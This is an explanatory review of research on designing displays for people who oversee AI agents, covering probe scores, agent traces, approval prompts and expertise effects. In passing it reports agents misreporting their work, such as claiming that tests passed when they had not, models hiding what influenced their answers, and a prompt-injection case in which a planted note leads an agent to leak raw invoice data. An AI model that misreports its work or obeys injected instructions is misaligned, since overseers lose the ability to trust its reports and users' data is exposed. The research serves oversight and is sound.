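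An agent's reports can also leave things out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the written reasoning of three models, which processed the hints as their own reasoning. The hints reliably changed the answers, but when the models were asked about this, their replies systematically left it out. Similarly, a progress bar based on an agent's own task list depends on which tasks the agent listed and what it counted as finished. Software that checks whether the files exist and the tests pass would be a better source for the progress bar.

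### What people do with a model's workings

These problems would matter less if people could spot wrong numbers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested this ability in a simple setting. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that used either two features or eight. Some saw how the formula worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The apartments and predictions were the same for everyone.

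For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's predicted price, making it far too high. People who could see the model's formula had the information they needed to notice this, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not see it. This happened in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and again in the second, with 750 people and lower prices. Those who saw the two-feature formula corrected the error less even though they understood the model better and were the best at predicting its output.

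In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and showing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In the fourth, with 800 people, showing the formula made them worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that all the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That fits cognitive load theory, but they inferred the overload from people's estimates. The message worked because the experimenters already knew which apartments were odd, whereas an overseer would need software that could recognise odd cases.

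These were members of the public using a simple formula, years before people supervised AI agents. More recent studies have tested how people learn to interpret a confidence score. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, 200 people saw an AI system's confidence in each of 50 answers and judged whether the answer was right. They learned immediately whether they were correct. The AI system was always right half the time, but the meaning of its scores varied:

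| How the confidence scores behaved | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People shown inflated scores accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of the people who used it never learned to read it well.

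People learned quickly because they received feedback after every answer, but an overseer may never find out whether a sentence that scored 0.91 was deceptive. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared human–AI teams with the better of the human or the AI alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse joint performance (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

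People sometimes trust AI too little. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to only 49.8%, so many of them would have scored higher by copying it. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect from a new interface for reviewing agents' work.

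*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%. Agreement between two probes could similarly reassure an overseer, even if both probes learned the same mistake from the same training data.

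### Overlays and confidence in the system

Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022), in *Designing for Confidence*, tested how the position of highlights affects trust in an AI system. In an online experiment, 206 people saw pictures that the system had labelled, with highlights marking the parts that had influenced the label. The highlights appeared either on the picture or separately on a black background. Participants then rated how confident they were that the system would identify the next picture correctly.

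Average confidence was 5.01 out of 7 with the overlay and 4.55 with the separate highlights. It was 5.27 when the label was right and 4.29 when it was wrong. Moving the highlights onto the picture therefore raised confidence about half as much as a correct label did, though it did not make the system more accurate. The published averages do not show whether the overlay raised confidence equally after right and wrong labels. If it did, the overlay made people more willing to trust the system even when it had just made a mistake.

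Karran and colleagues repeated the task with 19 people and used pupil size to estimate cognitive load. Position affected both load and confidence, but they found no evidence that it changed confidence by changing load. The estimate was imprecise (interval −0.89 to 0.41), so an effect of load in either direction remains possible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a display that is easier on working memory will help people better judge how much trust is warranted.

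### Making people think first

Some designers deliberately make AI advice harder to accept without thinking, for example by asking people for their own answer first or asking them a question about the advice before they can act on it. Psychologists call these designs cognitive forcing functions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites two papers whose titles state that such designs can reduce overreliance. The third apartment experiment fits this, since seeing the formula's workings no longer made people worse at correcting it after they had made their own estimates.

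*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also supports hiding the AI system's answer from people. On 122 questions where an AI system had low confidence, showing people its top two answers helped on the 46 it had got right but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the system's answers.

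*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports opposing evidence from a study in which 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion, and then received one of six kinds of support. Overreliance was common before they received the support. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned a correct answer 94 times out of 203.

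Showing the system's confidence improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Two other designs required more thought from users. One asked them to enter their own confidence, and the other asked them questions about the suggestion. Neither produced a significant improvement, and the researchers write only that these designs may have lowered performance. The paper can't settle the dispute because each design had only 18 users and the labels for some of the other designs are inconsistent.

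Applying cognitive load theory doesn't mean removing all effort. Having overseers make their own judgement before seeing the score adds effort, but that effort is part of their job. Putting the score in another window adds effort without prompting any judgement, so a poor layout is not a useful safeguard against overreliance.

The theory is less reliable at predicting what people do with the mental capacity that a better layout frees. Students about to take a test have a reason to use it for understanding, but an overseer with 200 more runs to review may accept the number and move on. An experiment could test this by showing one group scores integrated with the passage and another group scores displayed separately, having half of each group judge the passage before the score appears, and counting how many wrong scores people catch.

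Asking overseers to judge every sentence of a long run before showing its score would be impractical, but software could ask them to do this for a few passages. If it chose only high-scoring passages, overseers would soon learn that any passage it chose was suspicious. It would therefore have to include ordinary passages too, which would take more of their time.

### What to print beside a number

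An overseer needs to know where a number came from, how often it is wrong, and on what kinds of material anyone has tested it. For a probe score of 0.91, a display might provide the following, with invented figures:

| Information | Example | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Measured by a deception probe at layer 32 | Once, above the scores |
| Error rate | Flags 1% of harmless tokens and misses 20% of deceptive ones | Once, beside the total number of flags |
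| Range of validity | Tested on English coding tasks of up to 5,000 tokens | Once, with a warning beside any score outside this range |

The source label should distinguish "measured", "computed from outputs" and "reported by the agent", because identical formatting suggests that the three kinds of number are equally reliable. A low false-alarm rate can also mislead readers. In the 12,000-token run described earlier, the rate was 1%, but only 12% of the flagged tokens were flagged correctly. The share of correct flags is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it depends on how common deception is, which a designer usually can't know in advance.

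A probe can remain partly useful outside the range where its estimates are accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that their depth probes still ranked unfamiliar strings roughly correctly but estimated their depths poorly. For example, a probe might estimate depths of 11, 12 and 13 as 7, 7.5 and 8, which preserves the order but underestimates every depth. A display could then keep a ranked list and remove the numbers, provided someone had checked that the ranking still held.

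Putting three extra facts beside each of 40 scores would give the overseer 120 more items to read, most of them repeated. Printing the shared facts once avoids the repetition, but then the overseer has to remember them or look back. A warning that applies to only one score should still go beside that score. An overseer following a live agent may have time to read only the warning, so the software would have to check the range for them.

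## Reviewing the record of an agent's work

Most of what an overseer sees about an agent is words and pictures rather than scores. Agents usually leave a trace, a record of their steps, reasons and evidence. Someone who returns to a finished task has to use the trace to judge whether the result is right. Related parts of a trace can be separated on screen, just as a chart can be separated from a transcript. For example, a sentence about a web page may appear in one panel and a picture of that page in another.

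### What a reviewer has to match

Magentic-UI, an interface from Microsoft Research for an agent that operates a web browser, is a typical example. One panel contains text: the user's request, the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and the final answer. A second panel shows the live browser while the agent works, and it also stores screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the related screenshot.

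| Item | What the reviewer has to match it with |
|---|---|
| Step in the plan | The actions that carried it out |
| Description of an action | The screenshot of the page where it happened |
| Summary of several actions | Each of those actions |
| Final answer | The user's request, and the evidence for each part of the answer |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. To notice the mistake, the participant would have had to compare the number in the log with the picture of the cart. Showing that picture beside the log's text would have put the two numbers next to each other.

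The pizza task went wrong in one of nine attempts. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong figure. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

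These counts combine the agent's mistakes with the reviewers' failure to catch them. The study shows that people with the full trace still miss small errors, but it tested only one interface, so it can't show that the layout caused the misses. Participants also complained that the text was long and repetitive, which would be a problem in any layout.

### Summaries of the process and of the outcome

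The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited text explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases as links. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as a museum member not wanting to bring guests. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

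Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, each judged nine answers, three with each kind of summary. Two of every three answers were wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Every summary linked its contents to highlighted evidence, so the split-attention effect does not predict this ranking. The summaries differed in the information they presented. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else. An agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them. A list of requirements directs the reader's attention to whether the answer meets each condition.

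The evidence for this is weak. The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst summaries differ by six judgements. Each summary also came with its own tasks, some of which may have contained more obvious errors. People spent over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other summaries, and might have found more errors with the flowchart if they had studied it for as long.

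The specification also had a drawback that the split-attention effect does predict. It left out the order of events, so participants had to look elsewhere to find out how the agent had reached its answer. They opened the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text.

### Linking the list to the trace

In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled the text and screenshots to the relevant places and highlighted them. Clicking a highlight led back to the list.

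Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
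| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), but only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They caught the same number of errors with either interface. When they caught an error, they were about 40 seconds faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), although the 95% confidence interval, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. Across all answers, they were about 12 seconds faster. The evidence that confidence rose among people who missed an error (g = 0.85) is only slightly stronger, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Both calculations also treat several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

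Participants found errors faster with links between claims and evidence, as the split-attention effect would lead one to expect. One participant had struggled to find a small detail in a crowded screenshot with the original interface, and another thought they might have missed something without the highlighting. Jang and colleagues similarly found that spread-out instructions saved students time without making their work more accurate. Participants still had to do some searching with the links, because selecting one item hid the highlights for the others, and some participants found there were too many panels to follow.

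Cognitive load theory does not explain the extra confidence. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded in its trace that it was met, even if it was not. In those cases, a reviewer who followed the link saw the evidence that had misled the agent. Karran and colleagues' highlights on pictures raised confidence in a similar way.

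The experiment probably understates the value of a good interface, because participants could search the web and many did the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either layout. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. In another way, the experiment may overstate the new interface's benefit, because people wrote the annotations, and software writing them would make its own mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-4o in the comparison of summaries and on GPT-5 in the last experiment. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, whose errors may be rarer and harder to see.

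### What the agent did not find or check

A designer can overlay information only on what a screenshot shows. If an agent misreads a ticket price, software can draw a box around the price in the screenshot. But no screenshot shows a youth price that the agent never found, and pages it never opened have no screenshots. The reviewer sees an orderly series of pages with no sign that anything is missing.

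A requirements list has a place for missing information because it is based on the request, not on the agent's actions. "Find the price for a five-year-old" has its own line whether or not the agent found the price, and a question mark can go on that line. One participant ranked the specification first because only it showed what the agent could not find.

Assumptions are harder to list. The aquarium charged Washington residents less only if the buyer ticked a box, which the agent left empty. The empty box was on the page, but only two of the 12 participants in the original study noticed the assumption. To list this assumption, the writer has to realise that the box matters. In the last experiment, some participants became suspicious when a list contained few or no assumptions. Another participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

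Agents' summaries of their own work have similar gaps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. That figure mostly reflects the reports' brevity, because a typical session had 59 actions and four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Some individual claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files for text. Another reported a new pull request, a proposal to merge code, when it had only looked at existing records.

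The researchers suggest marking any claimed result that no action in the log checked, so that readers would see the missing check beside the claim that depends on it. This would require software that reliably matches claims to actions, but the language model the researchers used for the difficult cases agreed with a human reader on only 56 of about 100 claims. Its errors usually favoured the agent.

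Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan. The measure is coarse, since it reduces everything to sequences of six kinds of action, but the pattern is a problem for people who rely on the plan to learn what the agent did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company. Many treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do. If the agent departed from its plan, a developer who checks the final report against the plan may be reassured that the two match, although neither describes what happened.

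The developers also relied on passing tests as proof that code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the checks provided, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The screen showed the passing checks but not the untested cases, so it looked the same whether or not there was more to examine.

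Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time on successful tasks, compared with 43% on unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes. Monitoring software that counts clicks and keystrokes as signs of careful review could therefore give higher scores to reviewers who miss defects.

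### Remembering enough to approve an action

Many agents pause before a consequential action and ask for permission. The request usually describes only the next step, so the overseer has to remember the earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

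To refuse, the overseer has to combine three facts: the user allowed only totals, the file contains raw data, and the agent is about to send that file. None of them is alarming alone, so the decision is high in element interactivity. The facts are also separated, perhaps by a dozen steps. More generally, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone approving actions has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, while judging each step as an expert would and anticipating its consequences. They argue that current interfaces are not designed to support this.

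Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better layout would help. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23 s | 32 |
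| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, linked to the action | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33 s | 43 |

The last two rows come closest to a direct test of split attention in people who oversee agents. Both interfaces contained the same facts, but the linked version highlighted the relevant earlier events and showed their combined effect just above the decision buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, but it did not state that this broke the rules.

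After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The result favours linking, but there may be no effect. The saving of about five seconds per decision is slightly more certain. Workload hardly changed, which fits Schroeder and Cenkci's finding that better layouts seldom reduce measured load. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people the facts at all, which also required more time and effort from them.

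The two versions also differed in more than layout, because one stated the combined effect and so spared readers part of the reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of placing facts together from the benefit of having them already combined. The statement did not visibly help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

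Every statement in the experiment was correct. In a separate test without participants, the software behind the interface missed 7 of 120 violations and was inconclusive on 6 more. An overseer who had learned to rely on its statements might approve the seven with little thought. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing people with deliberately wrong statements to find out whether the links to evidence are enough to protect them.

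A better layout doesn't help overseers who have stopped reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the program does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so a high approval rate may not show that an agent is safe.

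Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that relying on agents gradually erodes the skills and attention that overseers need. Their position paper draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI, so it does not establish how fast this happens to people who approve agents' actions. If they are right, 20-minute sessions like those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would miss the effect.

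### Choosing what to read

Overseers often have more material than they can check, and the display influences how they handle it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience marking exams to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers. The participants had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, and later described this as inefficient and frustrating. One participant blamed the format, saying it looked like a normal pile of exams and brought back old habits.

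When the participants designed their own interfaces on paper, they asked for confidence scores, highlighting of the parts of an answer that decided the grade, and ways to sort the answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would have encouraged people to check every grade. Nobody tested these designs. One participant proposed starting with the grades in which the system had the least confidence, which would work only if those grades were more likely to be wrong.

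The problem grows when one person supervises several agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 14 people set up their screens to run coding agents in parallel. Ten kept every session in view so they could check any of them at a glance. Five of these divided their main screen between two to four sessions and noticed most changes of status, but the windows became so small that details were easy to miss. Keeping everything visible therefore avoids the drawbacks of tabs but makes it harder to see the details that reviewers need to find small errors. These observations of how people chose to work do not establish which arrangement helps reviewers catch more faults.

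*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the amount of review to the overseer's spare capacity. Its example is a submarine sailor who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices and also operates the combat system. The software would estimate the sailor's load from the submarine's circumstances, such as how many other ships are nearby and how often it has changed course. In quiet periods, the software would show more traces in full. In busy periods, it would handle routine alerts itself and show only the riskiest step of the most serious cases.

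The proposal has no supporting data, and Conklin and colleagues describe its central claim, that these signals predict how well people review, as a hypothesis. To discourage automatic acceptance, they would keep a record of every hidden trace and make the reviewer check occasional samples. Showing a single step would reduce reading, but in the invoice case no single step looked wrong, and an overseer who saw only the request to send report.csv would have had no reason to refuse it.

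## How prior knowledge changes which display helps

Hiding part of a trace is risky when the overseer needs it, but showing unnecessary information can also be harmful. Integrating two sources of information helps only when the reader needs both. When the reader needs only one, the other can make learning worse even if it is perfectly placed, which is known as the redundancy effect.

In one of their 1991 experiments, Paul Chandler and John Sweller followed industrial trainees for three months, using materials that readers could understand only by combining two sources. Trainees who used an integrated version did better throughout. In another experiment, people could follow the materials without combining anything, and the integrated version was no better. In three more experiments, Chandler and Sweller added commentary to material that was already clear, such as a diagram, and found that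 the commentary could impair learning even in an integrated layout.

Suppose a diagram of the heart has an arrow from the lungs to the left atrium, with the sentence "Blood flows from the lungs into the left atrium" beside it. Someone who understands the arrow still has to read the sentence, match it to the arrow, and realise that it adds nothing. Placing the sentence beside the arrow saves readers from searching for the part of the diagram it describes, but they still have to read it, and its position makes it harder to skip.

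A monitoring display can have the same fault. If an agent writes "I changed the expected value to match the output", a label reading "agent changes expected value" only repeats it. The label would be useful if the agent had instead recorded the step in a line of code that the overseer could not follow. A probe score does not repeat the text, because nobody can work out the score by reading it.

### When a label stops helping

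To a beginner, a push-button, a coil and a switch contact on a wiring diagram are three separate symbols. By matching a label to the symbols, the beginner learns that pressing the button sends current through the coil, which closes the contact. With practice, the same person forms a schema for this arrangement and recognises it as one thing. The label now contains nothing new, but the reader still has to use working memory to read it, match it to the diagram, compare it with what they already know and discard it.

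The expertise reversal effect is the finding that help which benefits beginners can lose its benefit or do harm as knowledge grows. From 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested it by training people in a narrow technical skill and comparing two versions of the material at different stages. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, gives the results in standard deviations. A positive number means that the version with more help did better:

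| Study and task | More help | Less help | Early | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, operation and troubleshooting | Wiring diagram with text on it | Diagram alone | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| 1998, finding faults | Wiring diagram with text on it | Diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| 2000, reading engineering diagrams | Animated diagram with narration | Diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| 2001, writing programs for relay circuits | Worked examples | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
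| 2001, writing equations for circuits | Worked examples | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| 2001, writing equations for circuits | Worked examples | Exploring circuits on screen | 0.69 | −0.33 |

Each comparison had only 17 to 38 trainees. Even with 38 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.66 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so at least three of the negative numbers could be due to chance. The benefit of extra help fell in every row, which is better evidence. In the 1998 study, trainees who had become more skilled also rated the diagram alone as easier to study.

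Most of these experiments compared help with less help or none, so they do not show where to put help that is kept. Studies of glossaries offer some evidence on placement. In 1998 Yeung and colleagues gave people a text with definitions either directly above the difficult words or in a list at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words (0.30), while university students did better with the list (−0.53). A replication the following year found larger differences in the same directions (1.08 and −0.79).

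This is probably because a fluent reader can ignore a list at the end but can hardly avoid a definition printed over a word. Contrary to the usual layout advice, it therefore helps to place information farther away, but only if the reader already knows it.

A probe score never becomes redundant in this way, because even an experienced overseer doesn't already know the score for a new sentence. With experience, though, overseers stop needing to be told what the probe detects, what the colours mean and why a high score matters. An experienced overseer might therefore do best with the scores on the transcript and the explanations in a separate panel, while a newcomer might need both on the transcript. Nobody has tested this combination on people who oversee AI.

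### How general the reversal is

A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers. People with little prior knowledge learned more with more support (d = 0.505), while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner given more support would outscore about 69% of beginners given less, and the average knowledgeable learner given less support would outscore about 67% of similar learners given more.

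The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. "Support" covered ways of teaching in general, so these figures do not estimate the effect of moving or deleting a label. They also do not show when a designer should delete one. Learning and the Brain points out that knowledge and support both lie on a continuum, with no exact line between a beginner and an expert.

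Difficult material may delay the reversal or prevent it. In a 2006 experiment by Lee and colleagues, middle-school students used a simulation of a gas that showed its temperature, pressure and volume as numbers, with or without icons such as a burner for temperature. The icons helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more when the lesson dealt with two of these quantities at a time, but they helped both groups when it dealt with all three at once. Following several interacting causes through an agent's long run may be closer to the harder lesson, so even an experienced overseer could still need the labels.

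There are also alternatives to the working memory explanation. In 1996, McNamara and colleagues found that readers who knew a subject answered inference questions better after reading a text with gaps in its explanations. On questions about what the text stated, everyone did better with the fuller version. They suggested that the gaps made knowledgeable readers think more actively. Learning and the Brain mentions another possibility, that too much support takes away an experienced learner's sense of autonomy.

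These explanations lead to different remedies for a monitoring display. If labels overload experienced overseers, the designer should remove the labels. If labels make these overseers passive, asking for their judgement before showing the labels might work just as well as removing them.

### What an overseer can be expert in

The "experts" in this research usually have narrow skill at a task rather than professional expertise. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, a 2018 article by Kalyuga, makes this distinction. Leahy and Sweller taught primary school pupils to read bus timetables and treated the same pupils as relative experts two weeks later. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistics, and the researchers created "experts" by giving some of them an introductory text with better examples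 and illustrations. The reversal appeared on the transfer test but not on the retention test.

Someone who has supervised software projects for 20 years differs greatly from these students. Paridon describes an extension of cognitive load theory to practising clinicians, in which experienced clinicians reduce extraneous load by recognising which information they can ignore. If this is right, redundant labels might hinder specialists less than they hinder trained students, but the extension still needs testing.

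Oksa and colleagues (2010) compared how well beginners and Shakespeare specialists understood extracts from the plays. Beginners did better with a modern translation and notes after each line. Specialists did better with the original text alone, and those given the notes reported higher cognitive load. They could not help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

An overseer who compares a label such as "agent is hiding a failure" with their own reading of the passage is doing part of the job, since the label may be wrong, although the same kind of checking is a distraction in a comprehension experiment. Labels could therefore slow experts down and raise their reported load but still help them catch mistakes. If a designer removed the labels because experts found them tiring, the experts would lose a chance to notice where a label disagrees with their own reading.

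An overseer also needs at least three kinds of knowledge, and having one does not imply having the others:

| Knowledge of | Example | Help it makes redundant |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Seeing that an agent cheated by changing a test's expected value | A note on why the step is suspicious |
| The model | Knowing that a deception probe may respond to a summary of someone else's fraud | A reminder of how probes mislead |
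| The display | Knowing that a dark background means a high score | A key to the colours |

A security engineer new to probes could do without the note about the test but would need the reminder and the key. An interpretability researcher reviewing an agent that prepares tax returns might need only the note. A single switch between "beginner" and "expert" modes would suit neither, because it would add or remove all three kinds of help at once.

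Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, describes a similar divide in workplaces between newcomers who know a lot about AI but little about the field and veterans with the opposite background. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reviews research in which experts processed familiar material faster and more accurately than novices but were no more accurate than novices in unfamiliar domains.

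Years of experience are a poor guide to which display someone needs. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) analysed professionals' work with AI and found that the quality of the work was lower when intrinsic or extraneous load was higher. Cognitive load theory predicts that intrinsic load should affect experienced people less, since their schemas simplify the subject, but the association between intrinsic load and quality did not vary significantly with years of experience (p = 0.93). This may be because years in a profession do not measure knowledge of the task at hand.

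A short test would measure that more directly. In Kalyuga and Sweller's method for school mathematics, students see a problem briefly and write down only their first step towards solving it. Students with a schema for the problem skip the early steps, while beginners write a small step or guess. Scores correlated with those from full tests at up to 0.92, and the test took as little as a fifth of the time. A version for overseers could show a flagged passage for a few seconds and ask what they would check first, with separate items to test knowledge of the task, the model and the display. The answers would be harder to mark than algebra, because a suspicious passage may have several sensible first checks.

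### Why specialists may gain little from explanations

Specialists may fail to benefit from an explanation of an AI system's output for reasons other than already knowing its content. Simkute reviewed research on professionals such as physicians and social workers and found that they often dismissed explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their work, and that the systems disrupted the way they normally made decisions. Many found the explanations frustrating and stopped engaging with them.

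These complaints call for different changes. A physician who finds an explanation too technical is new to the model and needs more help understanding it, so removing the explanation because "experts don't need it" would be the wrong change. An irrelevant explanation needs replacing, and one that interrupts the work may only need to appear at a different time.

Specialists may also trust their own judgement too much to use the advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithms' advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Ordinary users are more likely than specialists to trust the advice too much, according to research cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), because they are less able to tell when it is wrong.

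Specialists do not always gain less from explanations than novices do. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, concludes that expert users usually gain more. It counts both knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject as expertise. One study it covers found that people new to AI benefited less but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. In medicine, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that annotations improved accuracy by 5.7% among physicians from other specialties and 3.4% among radiologists. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, but this does not establish that the two gains differ. Explanations also often fail to make members of the public more accurate, so expertise cannot be the only reason when they fail to help specialists.

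### Three ways to serve different readers

When overseers need different amounts of help, a designer has roughly three options. The display can show the essentials first and put the rest behind a click, which designers call progressive disclosure or detail on demand. It can adapt to what each overseer seems to know, or it can stay the same for everyone, with training for those who cannot yet read it.

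Detail on demand is the easiest to build, but overseers have to know when to click. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends it after interviews in which people complained of information overload. Kalyuga found that giving learners control over instruction had harmed learning more often than it had helped, and that beginners especially needed guidance. In a 1994 experiment with second-grade pupils, those who knew little about the topic learned more from linked pages when the researchers restricted where they could go (0.53). The restriction made little difference for those who knew more (−0.13). A new overseer facing 40 collapsed panels may similarly not know which to open, and opening each one takes enough effort to discourage a second look.

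It also matters which information a display collapses. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI system's advice was right or wrong. People who said they relied less on the system tended to use the evidence more, while those who relied on it more tended to use its explanations. These are ratings and associations, so they do not show that evidence improves decisions. Still, a display that shows the explanation first and hides the evidence behind a click would make it harder to work independently of the system.

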